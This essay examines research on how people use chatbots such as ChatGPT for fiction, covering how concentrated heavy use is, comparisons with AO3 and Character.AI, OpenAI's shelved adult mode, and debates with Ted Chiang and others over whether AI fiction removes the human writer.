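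The counts for AO3 and WildChat also use different units. A work on AO3 may be a novel that took a year to write, while a conversation in WildChat may be one of a hundred attempts at the same page. So even a perfect count of names couldn't show that WildChat's users liked *Naruto* more than AO3's readers do.

### From tags to prompts

One user asked for a scene from *Persona 4*, a Japanese role-playing game in which teenagers investigate murders. The user wanted two of the characters, Naoto and Kanji, to have new outfits and reveal that they are evil. Naoto would be a "diva" with seven unpleasant or seductive qualities, and Kanji would be a "power-hungry buff brute". Both would be extremely overprotective and romantic towards each other.

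An AO3 reader could find part of this by combining the site's tags for the game and the couple, whom fans call "KanNao", with one for evil versions of the characters. The search would probably fail once the reader added the overprotectiveness or the outfits. AO3's writers can invent tags, so the search would more likely fail because the site has no such story than because it lacks the right tag.

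GPT-4 replied with a 332-word screenplay. Naoto and Kanji walk arm in arm into a food court, surrounded by a dark aura, and tell their friends what a great couple they make. Naoto smiles "wickedly". The user hadn't specified a location or any other characters, but the model chose the group's usual meeting place in the game and correctly named the friends who would be there.

AO3 still has some advantages. Its tags help readers avoid content as well as find it, and readers can see how many other people liked a story before they start it. A person who prompts a chatbot gets the elements they asked for but can't tell whether the story is good until they read it.

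Gupta and colleagues use this example to answer the writer Ted Chiang. Chiang argues that art requires choices at every scale, from the overall idea to the individual sentence, and that a person who prompts a model makes very few of them. They reply that some fanfiction readers may care only about the large choices, such as who the characters are and how they feel about each other. They point out that fanfiction sites already organise stories by character and relationship.

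That argument proves less than it seems to. Sites tag couples and plots because those are easy to label. Readers can't search for good dialogue, but they may still abandon a story that lacks it. The argument also doesn't fit the study's heaviest user. If only the large choices had mattered, one reply to the childbirth scene would have been enough, but the user kept restarting until a particular version turned out well.

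### How much did users write?

The *Persona 4* request is 64 words long, well below the median of 103 for opening prompts, but it still contains more instructions than most tag searches. The reply is 332 words long, close to the average of 385 that Gupta and colleagues give for WildChat. They don't say whether that average covers only fiction.

The median is calculated across conversations, so it mostly reflects the heavy users. The typical person who asked for a single story may have written much less. A median using one conversation per user would show whether that is true.

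Some of the longer prompts, including the childbirth scene and the Meredith Lexington plot, are already close to being stories.

### Can a predictable story be a good one?

Researchers who test AI fiction often give a model a short, general prompt, read one reply, and mark it down for being predictable or full of clichés. Gupta and colleagues object that predictability isn't always a fault in the genres people ask for, and that real requests are longer and more specific than the ones in the tests. They also criticize their own earlier work, quoting a prompt that asked for "a poem about family in the style of a sonnet".

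In the Meredith Lexington story, Meredith travels back in time and meets her mother, who is still a teenager. Her heart "skipped a beat", and she announces that she comes from the future. The user had asked for a time-travel story in which a daughter meets her young mother, and most people who want that story expect this scene, even though a creative writing teacher would cross out both details. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier scholars of romance and pornography who found that predictability is part of what satisfies readers.

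In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, Elkins (2026) explains why a formula may not be enough. Readers of a romance novel know from the first page that the couple will end up together, but not how two people who dislike each other could get there. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth is shocked to learn that she has misjudged Darcy, but a reader who looks back can see that Austen planted the evidence. Elkins calls this "narrative causation", meaning that events should be surprising when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards.

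Elkins argues that language models are badly suited to it because they write forwards, one piece of a word at a time, and can't work backwards from an intended effect. This is probably a smaller difficulty than it sounds, because a model can outline the story first and revise the draft afterwards. The user can also supply the twist, as the Meredith user did. Elkins cites a test in which AI systems did worse on questions about a whole book than about single sentences, but that test measured reading rather than writing.

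Gupta and colleagues are right that a reader may want a cliché, and Elkins is right that a reader can know the ending and still want to be surprised. Neither has ratings from the people who requested the stories.

### Do the stories all sound the same?

A predictable romance can please someone who asked for one, but it's a different problem if a model gives everyone nearly the same story regardless of what they asked for.

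Elkins describes two studies from 2025 that found this kind of sameness. Rettberg and Wigers examined 11,800 AI-generated stories set in different countries. In most of them, the main character lives in or returns to a small town, then settles a minor conflict by rediscovering tradition and organising community events. Brigham, in Elkins's laboratory, compared five AI systems and found that they reused the same names, places, jobs and themes. Immigrants in the stories mostly went to Chicago or New York. Indigenous characters were guardians of the environment, even when the prompt included a warning against stereotypes.

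Elkins blames the way companies train chatbots. They reward models for being helpful and avoiding controversy, which may also discourage the conflict that stories need. But she adds that such studies usually rely on default settings and generic prompts, such as a request for a 1,500-word "potential story". When she and a colleague further trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 on individual authors' work, the models produced distinctive voices but not long, coherent plots.

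Newer work also suggests that AI can do better than the default chatbot. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which, according to its title, readers preferred the output of AI trained on copyrighted books to the work of expert human writers. WildChat's users, by contrast, were asking an ordinary chatbot for stories.

A detailed prompt would probably have prevented the small-town plot. A user who asks for an evil Naoto in a new outfit won't get a story about saving the village fair. But the stories could still be alike in the parts the user leaves open. If someone runs the Meredith prompt thirty times, the plot will be the same because the user wrote it, but voices may also quiver in every version because the model tends to use that phrase. We can learn little from studies of generic prompts about repetition in what the model adds, which a heavy user would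 notice most.

In one blind test, people read eight very short stories about a demon, some by professional writers and some by AI, and gave the most votes to an AI story. *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, criticizes the winning story. The story opens with a demon licking the condensation at a bus stop "as if tasting the air for secrets", and the blogger's friends immediately argued about whether the demon was licking the glass or the fog. The blogger concludes that the prose has the signs of good writing, such as similes and striking images, but stops making sense when a reader tries to picture the scene.

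The same blogger thought another of the AI stories was well made but dull, and was just as rude about most of the human ones. One vote on eight stories can't show whether AI or people write better, and bored readers may have left without voting, but it does show that a story can please many readers and still fail when read closely. Someone reading a page about a favourite couple late at night may never read it that closely.

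### A better test

Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers use prompts as detailed as real ones and allow for revision, because users often ask again. A test based on their advice could work like this:

1. Take real requests from WildChat, with no more than one from each estimated user.
2. Run each request twenty times in separate conversations.
3. Ask people who enjoy that genre whether each story gives them what the prompt asked for.
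4. Compare the twenty versions, ignoring everything that the prompt specified.
5. Let the readers change the prompt and try again, and record whether they like the next version more.

The fourth step compares only what the model added, because a long prompt can make a model look more inventive than it is. If users specify different characters and cities, two stories will seem varied even if the model wrote the same dialogue for both.

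Researchers should also test the heavy users' prompts separately. Those prompts best show what most of the fiction conversations looked like, but a company that wants to please the average customer shouldn't tune its chatbot to those 200 users.

### Longer replies, but still no adult mode

Gupta and colleagues say short replies and refusals may have kept users from becoming absorbed in the stories. Reply length has changed much more than refusals have.

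The earliest version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the data could handle only about 3,000 words across the prompt and reply combined. GPT-5 can return up to 128,000 tokens, or word fragments, in a single reply to programmers who use it directly. This is very roughly 95,000 words, enough for a novel. Technical limits no longer keep stories to a page, and they didn't quite do so in 2023 either, since the average reply was far below the limit.

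Whether a model can keep a long story interesting is less certain. Both Elkins and Gupta's team say models struggle with this, but neither tested the models of late 2026. The hands-on experiments Elkins describes used GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are even older than the models in WildChat.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how models should behave, barred them from generating erotica except in "creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". Users in a forum thread, *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, disagreed about whether the rule allowed anything new. The exception leaves room for a sex scene in a serious novel, but it's hard to tell whether it also covers a page of erotica about two game characters.

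In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults starting that December. He defended the plan against critics, as Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (2025) reports. OpenAI then postponed this "adult mode" to the first quarter of 2026. In March it dropped that date too, and a spokesperson told reporters that improvements to the model's intelligence and personality came first, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*.

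Later that month, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, gives several reasons. Engineers found it hard to train a model that would write explicit material but not scenes of incest or bestiality. Investors saw little profit in it and a large risk to the company's reputation. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot.

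OpenAI also couldn't reliably keep children out. Its age-checking system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, as The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports. With 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million children.

ChatGPT's adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). OpenAI hadn't ruled it out, though ChatGPT could still refuse explicit requests. The company revised its Model Spec in October, but Mowshowitz judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

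Gupta and colleagues write that ChatGPT's restrictions "may soon be relaxed", but OpenAI had shelved that plan three months before they posted the essay in June.

People who want erotica can use other services. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok has looser rules and a "Spicy" mode, according to TechSpot. Specialised services such as RedQuill and My Spicy Vanilla turn fantasies typed in by users into stories. Gupta and colleagues report that these companies advertise their services as private, non-judgemental and free of filters, and that many of these services run on smaller, customised models.

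The 2023 and 2024 restrictions also make the 27% figure harder to interpret. Some people who wanted erotica may not have asked because they expected a refusal, which would make the figure understate demand. Others may have reworded their request in a new conversation after each refusal, which would raise the figure. A researcher could estimate the second effect by counting how often users followed a refusal with a similar prompt in a new conversation.

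## Do people use other chatbots for fiction as much, and as unevenly?

Fiction makes up less than 2% of what people ask ChatGPT for, according to OpenAI's figures, compared with 34% in WildChat. On services built for roleplay, fiction accounts for most use. It is less unusual for a few users to produce most of the stories than for fiction to reach 34%, since a small minority also wrote most of Wikipedia and most of the posts on Twitter.

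### The figures from other services

The best evidence on ChatGPT comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists. They used a language model to sort users' messages by topic. The sample was 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

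Fiction made up 1.4% of ChatGPT messages, and games and roleplay, a separate category, made up another 0.4%, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.4% is about 35 million daily requests for stories and poems. WildChat's 195,271 fiction conversations were collected over nearly thirteen months.

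There is no equally clear number for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Gupta and colleagues note only that WildChat's share of fiction exceeds an earlier Anthropic estimate. Anthropic's Economic Index, its main series of usage reports, sorts conversations by the work tasks they resemble, so it is poorly suited to finding people who use Claude to read stories for pleasure.

*State of AI* (2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that roleplay made up more than half of the text that OpenRouter sent through open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. OpenRouter passes programmers' requests to many companies' models, and programming dominated its traffic as a whole by late 2025. The study measured text in tokens, or word fragments. A roleplay app usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with every new line, so a long scene uses tokens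 far faster than a series of short questions.

Not all estimates from WildChat are as high as 34%. In a 2024 *Washington Post* analysis of nearly 200,000 English-language WildChat conversations, summarised by Vice, creative writing made up about 20% and sexual content 7%. Gupta and colleagues found sexual content in 10% of all English conversations.

| Service | Unit | Fiction or nearest category |
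|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2023–24 (Gupta and colleagues) | 573,453 English conversations | 34% |
| WildChat, 2023–24 (Gupta and colleagues) | One conversation per estimated user | 7.1% |
| WildChat, *Washington Post* analysis (Vice) | Nearly 200,000 English conversations | About 20% |
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 (Chatterji and colleagues) | 1.58 million messages | 1.4%, plus 0.4% for games and roleplay |
| OpenRouter, open-weight models | Tokens | More than 50% (roleplay) |

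### Why is ChatGPT's share so much lower?

It is fairer to compare OpenAI's 1.4% with the 34% than with the 7.1%, even though the 7.1% is closer. OpenAI didn't limit its sample to one conversation per person, so heavy users count for more than light ones, as they do in the 34%.

Much of the gap probably comes from how much people used each chatbot for other things. The typical WildChat visitor tried the chatbot a few times and left, so a few devoted users could easily dominate the total. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, who each sent an average of three or four messages a day. Their requests for recipes, emails and homework help make stories a smaller share of the total.

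WildChat's 202 heaviest fiction users were about 0.2% of its English-language users and averaged two fiction conversations a day. Suppose 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.4 million people, did the same. At WildChat's average of two and a half exchanges per conversation, they would send roughly 7 million fiction messages a day. That is only a fifth of the 35 million implied by OpenAI's figure, and 0.3% of all ChatGPT messages.

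So the low figure of 1.4% isn't evidence that devoted story users are rare on ChatGPT. ChatGPT could have as many of them per head as WildChat, though the comparison is inexact because WildChat's total includes everyone who used it even once in thirteen months, while ChatGPT's covers only people active in a single week.

WildChat also attracted unusual people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a different study with the same title, asked 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. They found that WildChat over-represents programming by a factor of four to seven compared with their sample, which fits Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Copilot. It also means WildChat's fiction share is high even though the extra programmers would have lowered it.

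The categories differ as well. OpenAI's team had its model give each message one of 24 labels, according to a programmer's copy of the instructions (cipherself, 2025, *openai-classifier-prompts*). The fiction label covers "poems, stories, or fictional content", and the examples include a sonnet and a rap about the ocean. But a request for ChatGPT to be a dungeon master, the person who narrates a tabletop game, goes under games and roleplay, and a request to improve a pasted chapter goes under editing. Gupta and colleagues' model example of fiction, "What if Arya was a Lady?", could easily have ended up under creative ideas or specific information.

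Counting story edits as fiction could raise OpenAI's figure noticeably, but not close to 34%. Editing accounts for 10.6% of ChatGPT messages, so if one edit in ten involved a story, fiction's share would rise from 1.4% to about 2.5%.

The difference between messages and conversations probably matters less than it appears. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that the 2025 study drew conversations evenly and then chose a random message from each, so a very long chat counted no more than a short one. The difference does affect mixed conversations. If someone asks for a story and then sends nine questions about tax, Gupta and colleagues would count the conversation as fiction, but OpenAI's method would have only a one-in-ten chance of picking the story request.

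OpenAI has since switched to sampling messages directly in a newer series, Signals, so a chat with a hundred messages has a hundred chances of being picked. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026 and covers only accounts that individuals manage. Trends are better judged by comparing months within Signals than by comparing its latest figures with the 1.4%.

### Are the companies leaving out erotica?

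Gupta and colleagues suspect that people use other chatbots for fiction as much, and as unevenly, as they use ChatGPT. Their reason is that the companies' reports don't mention this use, even though journalists have written at length about AI girlfriends and boyfriends. The team concludes that the companies "aren't exactly being forthright" and have little financial reason to be.

OpenAI's study couldn't show how much erotica people wanted, because none of its 24 labels is for sexual content. An erotic story would normally count as fiction, and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" is one of the listed examples of games and roleplay.

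Even if every fiction and roleplay message on ChatGPT were erotic, that would be 1.8% of all messages. Some erotica may be classified as editing, or as relationships and personal reflection (1.9% of messages). But for ChatGPT to match WildChat's 10%, most of the sexual requests would have to be in categories meant for something else.

Some erotica may also be missing from the sample. For Signals, OpenAI leaves out users who said they were under 18, users who opted out of having their messages used for training, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. The 2025 study was also limited to logged-in adults. Someone who asks for explicit stories has more reason than most to delete the conversation or opt out, and is more likely to be banned. All these exclusions would tend to lower the count of erotica. Most have an obvious justification, such as protecting children or respecting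 a user's choice, and they aren't evidence that OpenAI designed the sample to hide sex.

OpenAI could settle much of this by running its moderation tool over its usage sample and publishing the percentage of sexual content. Nobody would have to read a private chat.

Anthropic has published something close to that. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations and reported that romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of them. Gupta and colleagues cite a different Anthropic paper, about work tasks, so their claim is correct for that paper but too broad for the company.

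Still, the 0.1% doesn't measure demand for erotica. Anthropic first removed conversations about content creation, including writing stories and fictional dialogue, so its count would have excluded an erotic short story. It had also trained Claude to discourage sexual roleplay, which gave people who wanted it good reason to go elsewhere.

There is therefore good reason to suspect that company reports understate erotica. There is less evidence that the companies are being evasive, and nothing in their methods suggests that a tenth of ordinary ChatGPT conversations are about sex.

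### Where fiction is the whole point

Character.AI is a website where people create chatbots that play characters for other people to talk to. For *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2026) collected pages for about 3 million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. They analysed 2.1 million English-language greetings, the opening messages that set the scene.

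The percentage of conversations that are fiction would mean little on a site like this, because even a conversation with "Psychologist", a character with 197 million chats, is a kind of roleplay. The time people spend there is more informative. Lee and Joseph cite press figures from October 2024 showing that the site had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of over an hour a day on it.

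The average Character.AI user quite possibly spent more time on fiction than the average member of WildChat's top 2%. Two conversations a day, with two or three 385-word replies in each, would take less than ten minutes to read, though typing long prompts would add to that. More than half of Character.AI's users were 24 or younger, and the company banned minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, so the figures may have changed since.

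Lee and Joseph also measured how many characters came from existing works or were real celebrities. Software found names linked to a fandom in 53.8% of the greetings. The share fell to 25.5% under a stricter rule that required either a full name or at least two names from the same fandom. WildChat's 49% for fanfiction lies between these two figures.

People who checked a sample of Character.AI greetings by hand agreed that every match under the stricter rule belonged to a fandom, but they agreed for only 65% of the greetings that had just a single one-word name. The WildChat ranking of games and shows relied on first names such as Carol and Monika, so it may include some false matches.

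Tastes on Character.AI are closer to WildChat's than to AO3's. Anime and other animated series received 39% of the interactions with fandom characters, and video games received 17%. The Japanese superhero series *My Hero Academia* ranked first and Harry Potter fifth. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between WildChat and AO3 mainly to a few heavy users. But the Character.AI figures, which cover billions of interactions, suggest that people who use chatbots for fandom fiction may really prefer anime and games, perhaps because they are young. WildChat's particular favourites do seem to be peculiar to it, since none of its top four worlds is among Character.AI's top fifteen.

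The form of the fiction also differs. The heavy WildChat users whom Gupta and colleagues describe mostly directed a story from outside. On Character.AI, the greeting usually casts the user as "you" in a scene that another person has set up. Common subjects include school life, arranged marriages and toxic relationships. Lee and Joseph found that greetings tended to portray "you" as less powerful and more feminine than the other characters.

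About 48,000 characters, 1.6% of the total, received more than 80% of the interactions. This looks very like WildChat's headline result, but it measures how popular the characters are, so it can't show whether a few people do most of the chatting. Lee and Joseph started with creators featured on the homepage and worked outwards through the accounts those creators followed, so their collection probably also contains too many popular characters.

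### Is 2% behind 80% unusual?

Such unevenness isn't unusual on websites where people contribute content. In *Structural Differentiation in Social Media* (2017), Matei and Britt found that 1% of Wikipedia's editors produced 77% of its content during its first ten years. The top 2% must therefore have produced at least 77%, which is close to the 80% in WildChat. Both percentages leave out people who read Wikipedia without editing it or used WildChat without asking for fiction.

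Tweets were spread a little more evenly among users than ChatGPT's stories. Wojcik and Hughes of the Pew Research Center reported in *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) that 10% of American adult users wrote 80% of the tweets. If the number of tweets per user follows a Pareto curve, the top 2% wrote about 68%.

On fanfiction, Gupta and colleagues cite Vadde and So, who consider power users central to AO3 because their stories fill the site and keep readers coming back. They give no percentage to compare with the 80%.

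Private use of a chatbot is a closer comparison than public writing, and here the donated histories are useful. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, an average of 162 each. They don't give a share for the top 2%, but their other figures limit what it could be:

- A quarter of the people had between 15 and 60 conversations.
- Another quarter had between 60 and 193.
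- The top quarter had at least 193.

If everyone outside the top 2% had the fewest conversations possible for their group, with just one each in the bottom quarter, their conversations would still add up to about 63 per member of the whole sample, or 39% of the total. The top 2% therefore had at most 61%, and probably a good deal less, since most people in each group would have been above its minimum.

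| Activity | Published figure | Share of the top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction conversations in WildChat | 2% had more than 80% | More than 80% |
| Wikipedia content, first ten years | 1% produced 77% | At least 77% |
| Tweets by American adults | 10% wrote 80% | About 68%, estimated |
| All conversations in donated ChatGPT histories (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | Average 162, median 60 | At most 61% |

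General ChatGPT use in this sample was clearly less concentrated than fiction use in WildChat, partly because the researchers recruited active ChatGPT users, which left out most people who try a chatbot once. They also had each person's complete history and didn't have to guess from network addresses which chats belonged to the same person.

Fiction may also be more concentrated than chatbot use in general, since few people want a new story every evening but nearly everyone has emails to write. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the largest study of emotional conversations with ChatGPT, found a similar pattern. Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automatic checks on more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest signs. The team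 also ran a 28-day experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which very heavy users reported more dependence on the chatbot. The study counted emotional signals rather than stories, so it has no direct equivalent of the 80% figure.

### What probably carries over

A small minority of users probably accounts for most of the fiction on ChatGPT, as in WildChat. Use is similarly uneven in public writing and in emotional conversations with ChatGPT. The reasons to expect this in fiction aren't specific to WildChat either, since some people want far more stories than others and a chatbot can keep writing them.

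There is no reason to expect the exact figures to be the same for other chatbots. The top 2% of users would account for a smaller share of stories on a service with more casual requests, such as parents asking for a bedtime story. They could account for a larger share on one with no message limits and cheap, fast models. WildChat's 80% is still a believable rough guide to how lopsided this kind of use can be.

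The 34% figure is specific to WildChat and reflects its few devoted users and the study's broad definition of fiction. Even 7.1% is probably too high for ChatGPT, because WildChat's ordinary visitors behaved so differently from Copilot's.

It is harder to predict whether heavy users of other chatbots repeat themselves as much. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. On average, then, heavier use goes with more variety, but that average could easily include a small group who keep returning to the same scene.

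Donated histories could test this, but only with much larger samples. If 1.4% of the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected were fiction, they would have about 2,800 to study. Even if 500 of their participants had asked for a story, the top 2% would be ten people. OpenAI could calculate what share of fiction comes from the top 2% of people who ask for it, and how often those people repeat a prompt, across millions of users. It would need to publish only those two numbers.

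## Does AI fiction end the exchange between writer and reader?

Gupta and colleagues describe a "solipsistic reader-writer" who doesn't need a human author. The name comes from solipsism, the idea that you can be certain only of your own mind. The WildChat logs show that one person and a machine can produce a story together, but not that readers are giving up on human writers. So far there is better evidence of damage to the trust between fans who post stories and their readers.

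### The argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Fiction has always connected at least two people, a writer and a reader.
2. Fanfiction and self-publishing gave readers more power over what writers produce.
3. A chatbot gives a reader almost complete power over a story, at once.
4. A reader with that much power has no need of a writer, so the other person disappears.

Gupta and colleagues draw on the media scholar Henry Jenkins to discuss the growth of readers' power. Jenkins studies "participatory culture", in which audiences make things as well as consume them. In fanfiction, a standard example, readers often become writers, and their comments can change a story that is still in progress.

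The study also draws on Mark McGurl's book about fiction in the age of Amazon. Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing lets anyone sell an ebook and pays some writers by the number of pages people read, so writers who ignore what readers want can lose money. McGurl warned that treating the reader as a customer "who is always right" could eventually "defeat the purpose of reading fiction". In his view, people read novels partly to meet an author who makes independent decisions. The novelist David Foster Wallace expressed the same idea in a 1997 television interview, calling fiction an "exchange between consciousnesses".

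A chatbot doesn't insist on telling a story of its own. Gupta and colleagues add that companies train models to give users what they want, so a chatbot is even less likely than a self-published author to resist a reader's wishes. Jerrentrup and Villalba (2025) had already raised a similar concern in *When a Dialog becomes a Monologue*, which discusses how custom-made literature might affect its users and society.

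The argument is weakest where it moves from fanfiction to chatbots. Fans gained power over stories by joining other fans. A reader on AO3 who dislikes an ending can complain to the author, or write a different one and wait for comments. Chatbots give readers still more control but take away that company. The history of fanfiction therefore doesn't make solitary reading the obvious next stage, since fans may want both control and company.

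Users don't have complete control either. The user with the childbirth scenes restarted thousands of times because the model wrote the endings. They could have typed the ending themselves if they wanted full control, but they seem to have wanted some of the story to come from something other than themselves. Gupta and colleagues accept that the model supplies a kind of "other", though not a human one.

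### The comparison with pornography

Gupta and colleagues argue that solitary AI fiction has the same structure as pornography. People can get either immediately, in familiar genres and very narrow niches, as often as they like and without dealing with anybody else. Their comparison covers non-erotic stories as well as erotic ones.

Gupta and colleagues also expect AI fiction to provoke fears similar to those some critics had about online pornography in the 1990s. These critics saw it as a "solipsistic collapse", in which desire turned from other people towards the self, and worried about isolation, compulsion and the loss of intimacy.

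They take no position on what heavy use of pornography does to people, so they aren't arguing that AI fiction causes the same harm. They also accept that not all AI fiction is solipsistic.

The comparison with pornography convincingly explains the anxiety about AI fiction, but it is too loose to describe the users. Sitcom reruns are also familiar, repetitive and instantly available, and plenty of people watch them alone. Arousal sets pornography apart, and most of the fiction conversations aren't sexually explicit. Gupta and colleagues call the experience of AI fiction "bodily", but a chat log contains no evidence of that.

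Pornography also usually has human performers, and people make it for strangers, so it is an odd model for fiction whose main novelty is that nobody else takes part. A daydream is closer, and Gupta and colleagues themselves compare solitary AI fiction to "personal fantasy".

### Is there really nobody else?

Chat logs don't show what users do with a story after copying it out of the chat. Some people do share what they generate. In *Where the Wild Stories Are*, Minkel (2025), a journalist who covers fan culture, counted more than 5,000 works on AO3 with the tag "Created Using Generative AI", or about one in 3,000 of the site's stories. Minkel thinks many more people use AI without admitting it. Some fans also post their Character.AI chats as fanfiction.

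Someone who drafts a story with a chatbot and then publishes it is a writer with readers, even if their chat log looks the same as that of someone who reads the stories alone. Nobody knows how many of the WildChat stories were drafts or preparation for a game with friends.

Other people may also be present in the text itself. The model can write a passable vampire romance only because thousands of people wrote vampire romances first, and Gupta and colleagues say that the fiction they studied depended on human writers. They mention Roland Barthes, the French critic who described a text as a mixture of earlier writings with no single author behind it. A language model's output seems to fit that description almost literally.

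This weakens the claim that the user is alone, but it doesn't restore the exchange that McGurl and Wallace had in mind. When Jane Austen let Elizabeth misjudge Darcy, she decided what the reader should know and when. No fan whose work went into GPT-3.5's training made such decisions about Meredith Lexington. The fans' habits of phrasing appear in her story, but they weren't trying to tell its reader anything.

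Fanfiction, which makes up about half of the fiction conversations, is a harder case for the theory. Natsuki, a character in *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, has a personality because the game's makers gave her one. A user who writes scenes for her is still responding to their work, even if the makers never see the response. These stories therefore still involve another person, although the relationship now runs in one direction.

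Gupta and colleagues also fear that stories may become so personal that "nobody else cares", leaving book clubs and fan communities with nothing in common to discuss. But even customised fanfiction depends on a game or show that the user already loves and other people know. The worry fits original stories such as the Meredith Lexington series better, because they aren't based on a work that other people know.

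Private fantasy is much older than chatbots. Children invent long adventures that they never write down, and adults imagine conversations with characters from novels. A chatbot can now turn a private fantasy into finished prose that includes things the person didn't think of.

Whether anything is lost depends on what people would have done otherwise. Literature loses nothing if an hour with a chatbot replaces an hour of daydreaming, but if it replaces an hour on AO3, a fan writer may lose a reader and a comment. WildChat recorded only what people did inside the chatbot, so its data can't show which activity was replaced.

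### Ted Chiang's two arguments

Ted Chiang, who wrote the story behind the film *Arrival*, published the essay "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art" in *The New Yorker* in August 2024. Gupta and colleagues discuss two of its arguments. One is that art needs a great many small choices, which a prompt doesn't contain. The other is that art is communication between people.

Chiang estimates that a 10,000-word story takes roughly 10,000 choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred. *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* (Oliver, 2024) quotes these numbers in full. By that estimate, a person who gets the story from the prompt has made about 1% of the choices.

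By that arithmetic, WildChat's users contributed much more. The median opening prompt in the fiction subset is 103 words and the average reply is 385, so users supplied roughly 27 words for every 100 they got back. The printed Meredith Lexington exchange has the same ratio.

Counting words overstates the users' contribution, though, because their choices were mostly about the plot and the characters, and the model chose nearly all of the sentences. In the Michigan Public interview *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024), Chiang said that a novelist needs "control over every sentence", which no short prompt can provide.

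Oliver, a literary critic, objects that people can prompt again and again, and that each round adds choices. The childbirth user's re-rolling is an example. A photographer who takes 200 pictures and prints one also makes art partly by choosing. Oliver also thinks AI may turn out to be a new medium, which critics shouldn't judge by the standards of the novel.

In Erickson's interview *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), Chiang says a good tool is predictable, so an experienced user knows what each action will do. A pilot's controls work that way. But someone who reruns the same prompt can't know what will come back, and can only accept or refuse it. Refusing nineteen endings gives a user a strong veto, but not the kind of control Chiang means.

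Gupta and colleagues reply that some fanfiction readers may care only about the large choices. This only partly answers Chiang, whose claim is about what makes something art. Both could be right, because readers can enjoy a story that nobody would call art.

Chiang also imagines a person typing a plot into a kiosk, where a hidden librarian finds the closest existing book, changes the names and hands it over. Chiang says the person is a plagiarist if they then claim to have written it. That charge is serious for someone who sells the result, but it hardly applies to someone who only reads it and then deletes it.

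Another of Chiang's examples, closer to the case of the heavy users, is a machine that produces a moving picture at every press of a button. He argues that nobody could respond to each one with rapture, because knowing that another is always available makes them all disposable. The childbirth user seems to have treated most endings as disposable, yet kept asking for more for months, so disposable stories can hold someone's attention for a long time. A log can't show whether any of those endings moved the user deeply, which is what Chiang doubts.

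Gupta and colleagues agree with Chiang's essay that making art is "an act of communication between you and your audience". They use this point to explain what a solipsistic reader-writer would be missing.

Chiang doesn't expect much from writers who use the technology either. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he compares the technology's creative potential to that of scanography, a small genre of pictures made with document scanners. He may be right about its value as art, but AI fiction is already far more popular as a pastime than scanography.

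### What do writers and readers report?

In April 2025 a fanfiction writer with the username ellesthots posted on Reddit about one of her most devoted readers. For years she had released a new instalment of a long story every two weeks, lately while in graduate school and interning part-time. The reader had been putting each chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one early. The writer said "it hurt my chest" and called the AI "insulting and violating".

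Gupta and colleagues see this as a reader choosing speed over human connection, perhaps without noticing. But the reader was still reading the author's work, and was only filling the time until the real chapter arrived. The writer was the one who felt that something had broken. If she had stopped posting, the exchange would have ended because she withdrew, not because the reader no longer needed an author.

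Minkel quotes an anonymous Tumblr user who was also impatient: "Maybe if people updated more we wouldn't turn to ai." Some people who openly tag their AI stories on AO3 explain instead that few fans wrote about their favourite couple, or that nobody had written the exact story they wanted. These readers had no human-written version to turn down.

Custom novels are now on sale as well. Author Media's *For Week Ending September 4, 2026* (2026) relayed an account by Nicole Klungle, who writes for a publishing newsletter. A Facebook advertisement had offered her a "romantasy", a romance set in a fantasy world, with a heroine who shared her name. She bought two books from a company called Ember Novels and read the first as a test. Klungle was investigating a business, so her purchase is weak evidence of demand among ordinary readers.

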